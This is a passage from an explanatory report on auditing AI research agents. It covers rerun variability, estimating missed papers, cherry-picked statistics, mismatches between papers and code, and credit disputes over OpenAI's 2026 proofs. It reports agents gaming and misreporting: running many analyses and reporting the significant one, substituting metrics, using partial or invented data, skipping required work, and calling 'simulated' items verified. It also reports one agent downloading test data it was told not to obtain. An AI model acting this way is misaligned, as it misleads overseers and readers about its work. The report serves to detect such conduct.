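| GPT-6.1 Terra, 40 datasets (Liu) | 3 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, same datasets (Liu) | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, same datasets (Liu) | 3 | 12% |

The bottom three figures look better partly because Liu counted only whether the agent reported success. That has two possible outcomes, so even two coin tosses would disagree only half the time. Zhai and colleagues' agent was also wrong in 76% of its runs, and wrong answers can differ from each other.

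In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Zhai and colleagues allowed random choices at only one step per run. At the lower of two temperatures, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time on average when that was the first step and 32% when it was the third, because early differences have more time to grow. Randomness in how the agent reasoned about what it had read mattered more than randomness in its queries or summaries.

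In that experiment, the reports' findings varied more than their citations, the reverse of what happened with Google's agent. This is probably because Zhai and colleagues used a search tool designed to return the same results each time. Agents can evidently draw different conclusions from similar sources. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a company's help assistant that said in one run that production sandboxes, a type of software environment, "cannot be reset", and in another that they can be, "with caution".

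Developers can make an agent more consistent. Zhai and colleagues had their agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. Early in each run, it also kept only the search queries that several attempts had proposed. Disagreement fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. However, a query that only one attempt proposes may be the one that finds an obscure source, so filtering queries this way could also make an agent miss the same sources more consistently.

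### Holding the web and the model still

The simplest remedy is to save everything the search tool returns. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends publishing these responses so that others can replay a fixed log instead of recreating the live web. But the log covers only the original agent's queries, so any new query in a rerun will have no saved response.

A fixed document collection lets an agent search the same pages to answer new questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one with 100,195 web documents for 830 difficult questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the answers. The search tool must stay the same too, because switching to a better one raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% on the same documents.

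A collection built around 830 questions is little use for auditing a report on semaglutide, but larger copies of the web cover more subjects. *CORE* (2026) describes tests on about six million Wikipedia articles from November 2023 and on a general web collection of 553 million documents. These copies go out of date, and an agent searching them can't find anything they lack. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents read from a stored copy of the internet, so the company could rerun that search on the same pages if it kept the copy.

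To keep the model from changing, a researcher can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. No company can withdraw the downloaded copy, but the researcher needs suitable hardware to run it. Thinking Machines Lab also changed the serving software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test, the changed software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar fix, which also lets users set a random seed for each request. A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same reply on a busy server, because the rounding can still change.

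An agent can be unreliable even when the same model is still available. Liu ran the open-weight Qwen3-32B locally, and all three runs agreed on only 45% of the repeated datasets with no signal and 15% of those with the strongest signal. An open model also can't be used to test the consistency of a closed model that its maker has retired. Giving the task to a different model is a form of independent derivation, so a different answer wouldn't show that the original agent was inconsistent.

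### Estimating what both runs missed

Comparing two searches can help estimate how many relevant papers both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one run finds 80 relevant papers and another finds 70, with 56 in common. The second run found 56 of the first run's 80 papers, or 70%. If it was equally good at finding all the other relevant papers, its 70 papers are 70% of the total, so there are about 100:

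estimated total = (80 × 70) ÷ 56 = 100

Together the runs found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different papers, so they probably missed about six. Allowing only for chance, the total, including missed papers, could be anywhere from 94 to about 106.

The calculation assumes that finding a paper in one run doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Two runs of the same model usually violate this assumption because they tend to use similar search terms and the same databases, and to miss the same older or foreign-language work. Suppose there are 150 relevant papers, but the agent never searches in a way that could reach 50 of them. If the two runs still found 80 and 70 of the other 100, with 56 in common, the estimate would still be 100. The auditor would think both runs had missed six papers when they had missed 56.

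The estimate is therefore usually too low and is best treated as a rough minimum. A librarian's database search would make a better second sample than another run of the same agent, because it is less likely to miss the same papers the first run missed.

Some errors raise the estimate instead. If the auditor counts a preprint and its published version as different papers, the overlap shrinks, which increases the estimated total. The method also fails when an agent isn't trying to find everything. Two of the Google reports, with 79 addresses each and two in common, would give an estimate of more than 3,000 relevant pages. Many of those pages probably contain the same information, and the agent needed only one of them. Pykälä and Kaski found that most types of named item were still accumulating steadily at the tenth run, so even ten reports were far from a complete list.

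### A few full reruns or many repeats of one step

If the auditor doubts what the agent found, they should rerun the whole search a few times. If they doubt a judgment the agent made from evidence it already had, they should restore the run to just before that judgment and repeat only that step many times.

For example, the conclusion about semaglutide may depend on the agent's choice of list prices over discounted ones. The auditor could use the saved pages to have the agent make that choice 50 times. If it chose list prices 30 times, the headline figure would depend on a choice that could almost as easily have gone the other way.

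Repeating one step gives much more precise results than full reruns for the same money. If three full reruns all match the original answer, the agent could still give a different answer up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 20 matching repeats, the limit is 14%. *DR Tulu* puts the cost of OpenAI's 2025 deep research agent at about $1.80 per question, so 20 full reruns would cost about $36, but someone would have to read and compare 20 long reports. Cost also becomes a problem for researchers testing many questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes running most models 64 times per question but a deep research model only eight times, because of the cost.

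Repeating a step with the same inputs can make an agent look more consistent than it is. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested how well AI systems organize research papers. Scores barely changed when every run received the same papers, but varied more when the systems had to find the papers themselves. Fifty matching choices therefore show that the agent interprets those pages consistently, but they don't show whether it would find them again.

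An auditor who doesn't know which step decided the result can start with three full reruns. If the answers differ, the auditor then compares the traces to find the earliest difference in sources or assumptions that could explain the disagreement, and repeats that step. Differences in wording appear almost immediately and are mostly unimportant.

Small changes in an agent's success rate take many more runs to detect than large ones, and halving the change quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues on a set of 500 coding tasks, where detecting a two-point improvement required about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a one-point improvement required about 36.

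### Does a different path count as a failure?

One objection is that a rerun hasn't reproduced anything if it reaches the same answer through different queries and sources. In computing, people often expect the same code and data to give the same output, and most reruns of research agents don't meet that standard.

The standard is right for a replay. If the saved script and price lists no longer produce 40%, something is wrong with the record. For a rerun, whether the standard is right depends on the claim. The price of semaglutide doesn't depend on which page an agent opened first, and *When Search Agents Should Ask* points out that two runs can take different paths and both succeed. Finding the same price in a government list and an insurer's records is better evidence than finding the government list twice, as long as the insurer didn't copy its figure from the government.

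The objection is much stronger for claims about the search. If a report states that it covers all the relevant studies, and a rerun finds largely different ones, that claim is wrong even if both reports reach the same conclusion.

The path also matters when one run had no evidence. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* describes a case where someone asked the help assistant whether a certain product was a data management platform. One run searched the documentation before answering, and another answered without searching. Even if the two answers had matched word for word, the second would have added little support to the first.

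## Looking for failed attempts and omitted evidence

A report can mislead even if every fact in it is right and every calculation can be reproduced. The agent may have run many analyses and reported only the best one, dropped sources that disagreed with its conclusion, or replaced the agreed measure of success with a more flattering one.

### How many attempts make a false finding likely

Statistical results usually come with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a test has a 5% chance of giving a false positive when no real effect exists. If an agent runs 20 independent tests under those conditions, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

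| Independent tests, no real effects | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a case in which a supervisor wants to publish only one of 12 experiments, with p = 0.031. If none of the 12 effects were real, at least one experiment would still have a p-value of 0.031 or lower about 31% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0042, so the result no longer counts as significant.

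Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance of a false positive is usually lower than in the table. But a correction can also be too weak, because it's hard to know how many analyses to correct for. Suppose an agent stops after its third analysis because that one was significant. Correcting for three may not be enough, since the agent might have gone on to 20 if the third hadn't been significant. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found that agents' own corrections don't solve the problem, because the list of analyses they correct for itself depends on the data.

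The main experiment used data from a simulated trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants. The program had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. The agent was asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and could choose the outcome, the participants and the exact regression. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna presumably tried different subgroups and regressions too.

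The analyses were sound. When the researchers ran programs Luna had written for similar trials on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1–5.9% of the time, as they should. This makes the problem very hard to spot from a finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fit 100 versions of an analysis and reported one. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare, and the reported findings tended to match those beliefs. Yet 137 of the 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and most of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 passed 31 of them.

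Newer models may be harder to steer with assigned beliefs. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, the beliefs made almost no difference. But Luna also found something significant in nearly every empty dataset, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another.

### Counting the attempts

An auditor with the trace can count every time the agent estimated an effect or scored a method. The count should include attempts from abandoned branches, other agents in the run, and earlier runs of the same task. Then the auditor should find the step where the agent, or the software around it, selected what to report.

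The agent's own description of its search is a poor substitute for this count. In a test on survey data about immigration, Luna ran one regression and logged that trying the other outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". After running the same regression on six outcomes, it picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". On a different dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks". That was good practice, but readers still need to know how many looks there were.

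Sometimes the software around the model selects which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step of two research systems five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data. They then swapped the test scores so that the weakest project had the best one. Test scores should play no part in this choice, because picking the highest of several inflates the reported result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest project before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the other system, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

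They also measured how well a language model could detect this kind of selection. It caught 32% of cases when given only the paper and 67% when also given the logs and code. In both conditions, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects. Both research systems and the detecting model date from 2025, but access to the logs and code evidently doesn't make selection obvious.

### Comparing the plan with the report

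The prompt and the agent's plan usually state which analyses the agent should run and how it should measure success. The auditor can list each planned item and note whether the agent ran it, changed it or left out its result. Plans often change for good reasons, so it matters whether the agent made a change before or after seeing the results. The order of steps in the trace should show this.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer could reproduce the reported numbers in every first draft the agents wrote, and objected mainly to the interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. In another project, scrambled inputs had changed the outcome as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying its claim if this happened, but didn't apply it in the abstract.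 The agents corrected both drafts after the review.

A mismatch can also arise when an agent changes its method late in a run. In a case from *RIDAR* (2026), an agent was choosing several image classifiers to combine, and checked its choice by repeating the selection on 40 resamples of the data. The three main classifiers were selected in 38, 25 and 22 of the resamples. The agent then added another classifier without repeating the check. It reported that the selected core appeared in more than 90% of resamples, which was true of only one classifier.

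Luo and colleagues specified two measures of accuracy, but The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, substituting measures such as training loss. They found no evidence that it was choosing measures that made its results look better. In another experiment, they deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, the same system used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracy above 97%. The system didn't always disclose this in its papers. A score above a known ceiling is therefore a good reason to check which data the agent used.

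Agents may also do less than the task requires. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the traces of 64 submissions to open scientific problems and found agents replacing required work, without permission, with fewer experiments or an easier comparison.

Such gaps seem to be common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight models on 100 research tasks and recorded 46 to 77 gaps between report and trace per model, along with 52 to 79 omissions of limitations. The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provide some contrary evidence. The researchers who read the logs found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and gradually dropped them in favor of negative results, although seven of 11 people surveyed expected the agents to cherry-pick.

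### Comparing the paper with the code

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five research systems, including their own. The papers covered five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to move data between cloud providers. The researchers reran each submitted program to check whether it earned the reported score, except for one problem whose scores depend on the hardware. A language model then judged whether the code did what the paper described.

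| System | Reported score confirmed | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |

In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the score in the paper came from a different experiment than the submitted code. In one case, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment with one component removed. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. However, one of the four papers understated its score, so the system may sometimes have mixed up its experiments. DeepScientist's only failure came from treating a metric as higher-is-better when lower was better.

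ScientistOne's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other systems to these problems. They acknowledge that a poor fit partly explains The AI Scientist v2's low result on the code-matching check. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing files rather than false claims. One of ScientistOne's own papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing rule that never called one. None of these checks counts attempts, so a paper could pass them all and still report only the best of 100 runs.

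Confirming the numbers is not enough, because the code that produced them may not match the paper. Shen and colleagues manually audited the 96 repositories in their collection that were complete enough to check. They reproduced the reported results in 33, but the code for eight of those didn't match the paper. Of all 96 repositories, 28 had at least one mismatch, most often a substantially different method or a leak of test data. One paper in the collection credited an improvement to one statistical technique when the code used another.

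Their automated auditor is useful for deciding where to look, but a person has to confirm what it finds. Its published rates imply that it flagged 39 repositories for mismatches, 23 of them correctly, and missed five others that had mismatches.

### Looking for contrary evidence

To find sources the agent dropped, the auditor can list every page it opened, remove those the report cites, and read the rest, starting with pages that bear on a decisive claim. Most of the uncited pages will be duplicates or irrelevant, so a long list isn't suspicious by itself. In the invented semaglutide record, this check would find the hospital buyers' report with the lower price. If the agent gave a reason for dropping a source, the auditor should check whether the same reason would also rule out sources it kept.

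Agents often encounter evidence of a mistake and continue anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued. For example, a checking agent noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Searching a trace for words like "simulated" or "unexpected" may find such cases with little effort, but it would miss the 41 runs in which the agent never mentioned the evidence.

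*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this behavior, covering more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields with models from 2024 and 2025. It used a language model to label each step in the traces. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence and then didn't use it. Only 26% of traces showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks built around testing hypotheses (60%). There may be little to revise in a routine procedure, so the 68% figure probably overstates how often ignoring evidence does harm.

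Agents may also rely on what they already know instead of the data they are given. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about gene activity in cells, then removed or reversed the relevant evidence. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left". Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but only 41% of their answers met all three criteria: they were correct, responded when the evidence was removed, and followed it when it was reversed. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. An agent can reasonably stick with a well-established fact, but its report shouldn't present that fact as a finding from the new data.

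The list of opened pages and any score for contradiction transparency cover only what the agent's own searches found. An auditor should therefore search for the opposite conclusion, such as "semaglutide raises hospital spending", and for trials that researchers registered but never published.

### Testing the result on fresh data

The clearest test of a selected finding is to run the finished analysis, unchanged, on data that was not used to select the finding. This is a single new test with a 5% chance of a false positive, however many analyses the agent tried. The auditor can set data aside before the agent's run or collect more afterward. The agent must not be able to access any data set aside, since Queen and colleagues found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data they had told it not to obtain.

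A real effect can fail this test by chance. When Gunsilius and colleagues built a modest true effect into their imaginary trial, the agents' chosen analyses detected it in 68% of new datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

Scientists also guard against selection by preregistering, or publicly recording an analysis plan before seeing the results. This works less well when a language model does the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can try the analysis on an available model as often as they like before registering it. The paper proposes registering the plan for the next model, which nobody can try yet.

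If there is no fresh data, reruns can estimate how strongly the agent selected. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random subsets of the original data. They count how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as good as it did originally, and how often otherwise:

corrected p = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the original p-value, *a* is the share of favorable subsets on which the agent chooses the analysis again, and *b* is the share of the other subsets. If the two shares are equal, the p-value doesn't change.

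They tried this on data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food employment. Luna reported a rise in employment with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favorable subsets and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer clearly passes the 0.05 threshold.

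In the imaginary trial with no effects, the correction cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. But the minimum-wage example took about 3,000 reruns, and in the trial with a modest true effect, the corrected test detected the effect only half the time. The correction also requires an agent that sometimes repeats its choice of analysis. For 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, none of the reruns repeated the original analysis.

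Miao and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, at about $100 per question. Agents generate many reasonable analyses of the same data, and the auditor sees how extreme the reported result is among them. This check can miss a selective search, because such a search can still produce a typical-looking result. Luna's immigration result was unremarkable among 811 such analyses, yet Luna chose it on 16% of favorable subsets and only 6% of the others.

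### When unreported failures matter

Failed attempts don't make a checked proof less certain, and much the same is true of a program with an exact score on the one problem its user needs to solve. But if the scores come from a sample of test cases, the best score among 100 programs is probably due in part to luck.

The strength of a statistical finding depends partly on the number of attempts. A p-value of 0.03 from one planned test is much stronger evidence than the same p-value from the best of 20 tests.

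The number of attempts also matters for claims about a system's reliability. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that there was no news of how many problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model attempted only those ten problems, it solved all of them for at most $20,000. If it attempted 500 at $2,000 each, it solved 2%, at an average cost of $100,000 per solution.

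A mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a new problem would want to know which of these is closer to the truth. Until OpenAI publishes the number, the results show that the model can solve some hard problems, but not how often it succeeds.

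## Tracing the key idea to earlier work

Mathematicians who read the proofs of OpenAI's ten results recognized ideas from earlier papers, and one of them accused the company of plagiarism. A Lean check can't settle whether a proof's ideas came from earlier work.

An auditor checking credit has to find out whether the key idea appeared in earlier work and, if so, how it got into the new proof. If an earlier paper contains the argument, the new paper should cite it even if the model never saw it. How the idea got into the proof matters mainly for deciding whether anyone is to blame. Under US federal rules, for example, a finding of research misconduct requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

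### How an idea can reach a proof

| Route | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a page containing the idea | Search log, snapshots, and the point in the trace where the idea first appears | Whoever ran the agent |
| The model learned it in training | The earlier text in the training data | The developer, unless the data is public |
| The people running the agent supplied it | Prompts and later messages to the agent | Those people and the provider |
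| The model trained on another user's private work | The user's drafts and account settings, and the dates of the user data in each training set | The user has the drafts, the developer most of the rest |
| The model rediscovered it | Only the lack of evidence for the other routes | Nobody |

The first route is the easiest to spot. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a TechCrunch report about ChatGPT solving a version of an Erdős problem. The model's visible reasoning showed that it had found a 2013 post on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, in which Noam Elkies of Harvard had solved a similar problem. ChatGPT's proof differed from Elkies's in important ways, but an auditor with access to that reasoning would know which post to compare it with.

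Rediscovery is the hardest explanation to establish. It is likely if the earlier paper came out after the model's training data ended and no log records the agent opening it. But if the paper has been on the public web for ten years, an outsider can almost never rule out that the model trained on it.

### Old ideas in the ten results

In one of the disputed proofs, OpenAI's model improved the best known upper limit on how tightly equal balls can fit together in a space with 1,000 dimensions or more. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof depends on an argument presented as original. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published that argument with a collaborator in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

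Leaving out the source of a central argument is a serious fault, and OpenAI's staff share responsibility for it because they prepared the manuscripts with the model. But the omission doesn't show that anyone acted deliberately, because a model can produce an argument without indicating its source, and the staff may not have recognized the argument.

The other case is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite piece of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't.

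The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. According to Howlett, Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote both. But the Rényi Institute, where Gábor Kun works, credits one result to Kun and the other to Kun and Thom together. The institute is more likely to be right about its own researcher's work, so Howlett's article, which is about missing credit, may have given some credit to the wrong person.

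In this case the announcement was more at fault than the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. The announcement originally said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers showed otherwise. OpenAI then changed the wording to call each one a "long-standing open problem".

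OpenAI also argues in the announcement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what people and the system contributed. It takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness and says its system generated the arguments. Identifying who produced the proofs doesn't resolve Miller's complaint, which is about whose idea one of them uses.

A proof can depend on old ideas and still be an achievement. Mathematicians often make progress by combining known results, and Thom called the proof about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Knowing where the ideas came from also helps people build on them. MathWorld lists two papers from August 2026 with further non-sofic groups, one by Fournier-Facio and one by Kun and Thom.

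### Searching for the key step

A search for the theorem about groups would have found no earlier proof, because the theorem was new. Specialists found the connection to earlier work by reading the argument. Fournier-Facio said he engaged with the argument as if a human had written it. On MathOverflow, someone asked what the key new ideas in the proof were, and Thom posted a summary.

An auditor can work in a similar way:

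1. Find the step that makes the proof work, leaving aside definitions and routine calculations.
2. Restate it without the paper's notation, using the terms that neighboring fields would use.
3. Search for that statement, then look through the papers that the closest matches cite and the later papers that cite them.
4. Send the step by itself to people who work on similar problems, and ask whether they have seen it before.

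The first task can be surprisingly hard with an AI-written paper. Another of the ten results is about two players who share quantum states and play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper explains routine setup at length, then introduces its crucial step in Section 4, which uses a transformation to align the players' quantum states, as if it were obvious. Yuen asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar, and an auditor can begin the fourth task with little effort by making a similar request.

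OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows why an auditor should search other fields. The conjecture is about points in a plane, but according to Quanta Magazine, the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. One starting point of the proof is to construct many algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations) of size 1. This construction uses the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, two items must share a box) and resembles an earlier idea of Michel, Soundararajan, Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Someone searching only for work on distances between points would probably have missed that earlier idea.

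AI systems can help with this search. GPT-5, for example, found existing solutions in the literature to ten Erdős problems. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* recounts that an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced these in October 2025 as solutions to "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that critics accused the company of overstating the model's role. The literature search was still useful, and an auditor could give a similar system the key step of a new proof and ask for earlier versions.

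### Why matching text misses ideas

If a model's training data is public, an auditor can search it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace compares a model's reply with trillions of tokens of that data. It highlights long, distinctive passages that appear word for word in both and links to the documents that contain them. Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's models because the company hasn't released their training data.

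Even with the data, matching words is a poor way to find a reused idea. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, one book might tell readers to multiply all the primes on their list and add one. Another might write N = p₁p₂…pₙ + 1 and look at the factors of N. The idea is the same, but a search for long matching passages would find nothing. A model can likewise learn an argument from one paper and restate it in different notation.

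False matches are also common. The phrase "by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality" appears in thousands of papers, so finding it in a proof doesn't help identify the proof's source. A distinctive match is better evidence, but it shows only that the model could have learned from the text.

Software that compares meanings instead of exact words could catch some restated arguments. It would also return many passages on the same subject that don't use the same idea, and a mathematician would have to sort through them.

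The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the earlier paper and see whether it still finds the proof. Retraining a large model would be far too expensive, and lecture notes or later papers might contain the same argument. A much cheaper test is to turn off search and ask the model to explain the earlier paper's argument. If it can, it probably learned about the paper in training. If it can't, it may still have learned the argument but not who wrote it.

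### Plagiarism without knowing it

Feng and colleagues, who ran Google DeepMind's Erdős project, warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI, in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and the people publishing the result might believe it is new. The team found no earlier publication of five of the solutions but calls them only "seemingly novel", which is about as strong a claim as a literature search can justify.

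People also reuse ideas they have forgotten reading, but mathematicians may give a person more benefit of the doubt than a model. A passage quoted by a commenter on Slashdot explains why. When a human author doesn't cite closely related work, colleagues assume the author didn't know about it, because professional norms require citing work that influenced a proof. That assumption is much weaker for a model that has trained on a large part of the literature and doesn't reliably record what influenced it.

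People publishing an AI proof should search for earlier versions of its key step before calling the step new. The Leiden Declaration already asks authors to look for such sources. They shouldn't assume that every uncited idea is copied, but if they find an earlier version, they can cite it without knowing whether the model remembered or rediscovered it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search can't find an idea that exists only in someone's private drafts. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is partly about such drafts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been trying to show that fluid equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite, even when the outside force on it is smooth.

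Both AI-assisted teams were building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the pair combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into one solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but these forces can add up to one that is too rough for the prize problem. Both teams appear to have found a way around this.

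| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup with smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that someone has solved two of the prize problems, and starts its own effort |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
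| September 6 | OpenAI staff speak with Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results just before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI releases its proof about 12 hours later |

Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, staff said the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

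OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before that work was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company acknowledged that the rumors had prompted its effort and recognized the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. Its own agents had solved the version with no force.

The two sides also disagree about how the company handled credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, twice pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

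It isn't clear how similar the methods are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", but Buckmaster disputes this. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

That similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI used the drafts. OpenAI gave its agents every official version of the problem, including those with an outside force, and the agents' stored copy of the internet may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI's paper places its construction in a line of research that includes those papers. Two teams starting from the same published method would probably produce similar proofs without seeing each other's work.

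An auditor should therefore look for steps that are in the private drafts but not in the published papers. Suppose the drafts have 12 main steps, nine of them published by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Finding those nine in OpenAI's proof wouldn't show whether the drafts were copied. If the proof also contained the other three, the auditor would check where each one first appears in the trace. An agent that reached a step after many failed attempts may have worked it out itself. A step that first appears in a staff prompt must have come from somewhere else, perhaps another group of agents. If an agent produced a finished step without any visible work, the step may have come from training or from reasoning that the trace doesn't show.

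The rumors also need checking. Competitors who hear that someone has solved a problem learn that it may be worth a large effort. Terence Tao warned that this could discourage researchers from sharing promising directions. A rumor that also mentioned a smooth force would have revealed much more. OpenAI mentions only rumors that two prize problems had been resolved, and an auditor would need the staff's messages to find out whether they had heard anything else.

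### From "cannot rule out" to "impossible"

In its September 8 announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out, though it considered it unlikely, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. This is compatible with its claim that nobody accessed the pair's data to solve the problem. Opening a user's files during a run normally leaves an entry in an access log. If the model trained on that user's conversations months earlier, the record of the run wouldn't show it.

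Account settings affect how likely this is. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. Popular AI reports that the rule for personal accounts also covers Codex. Live Science could not determine which kind of account Buckmaster had used.

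OpenAI made a stronger statement to the New York Times on September 9, saying it was "impossible for Dr. Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months" to have affected the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement. Awan (2026) writes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI had investigated and added this conclusion to its own report as an update. Neither article explains how the company reached it.

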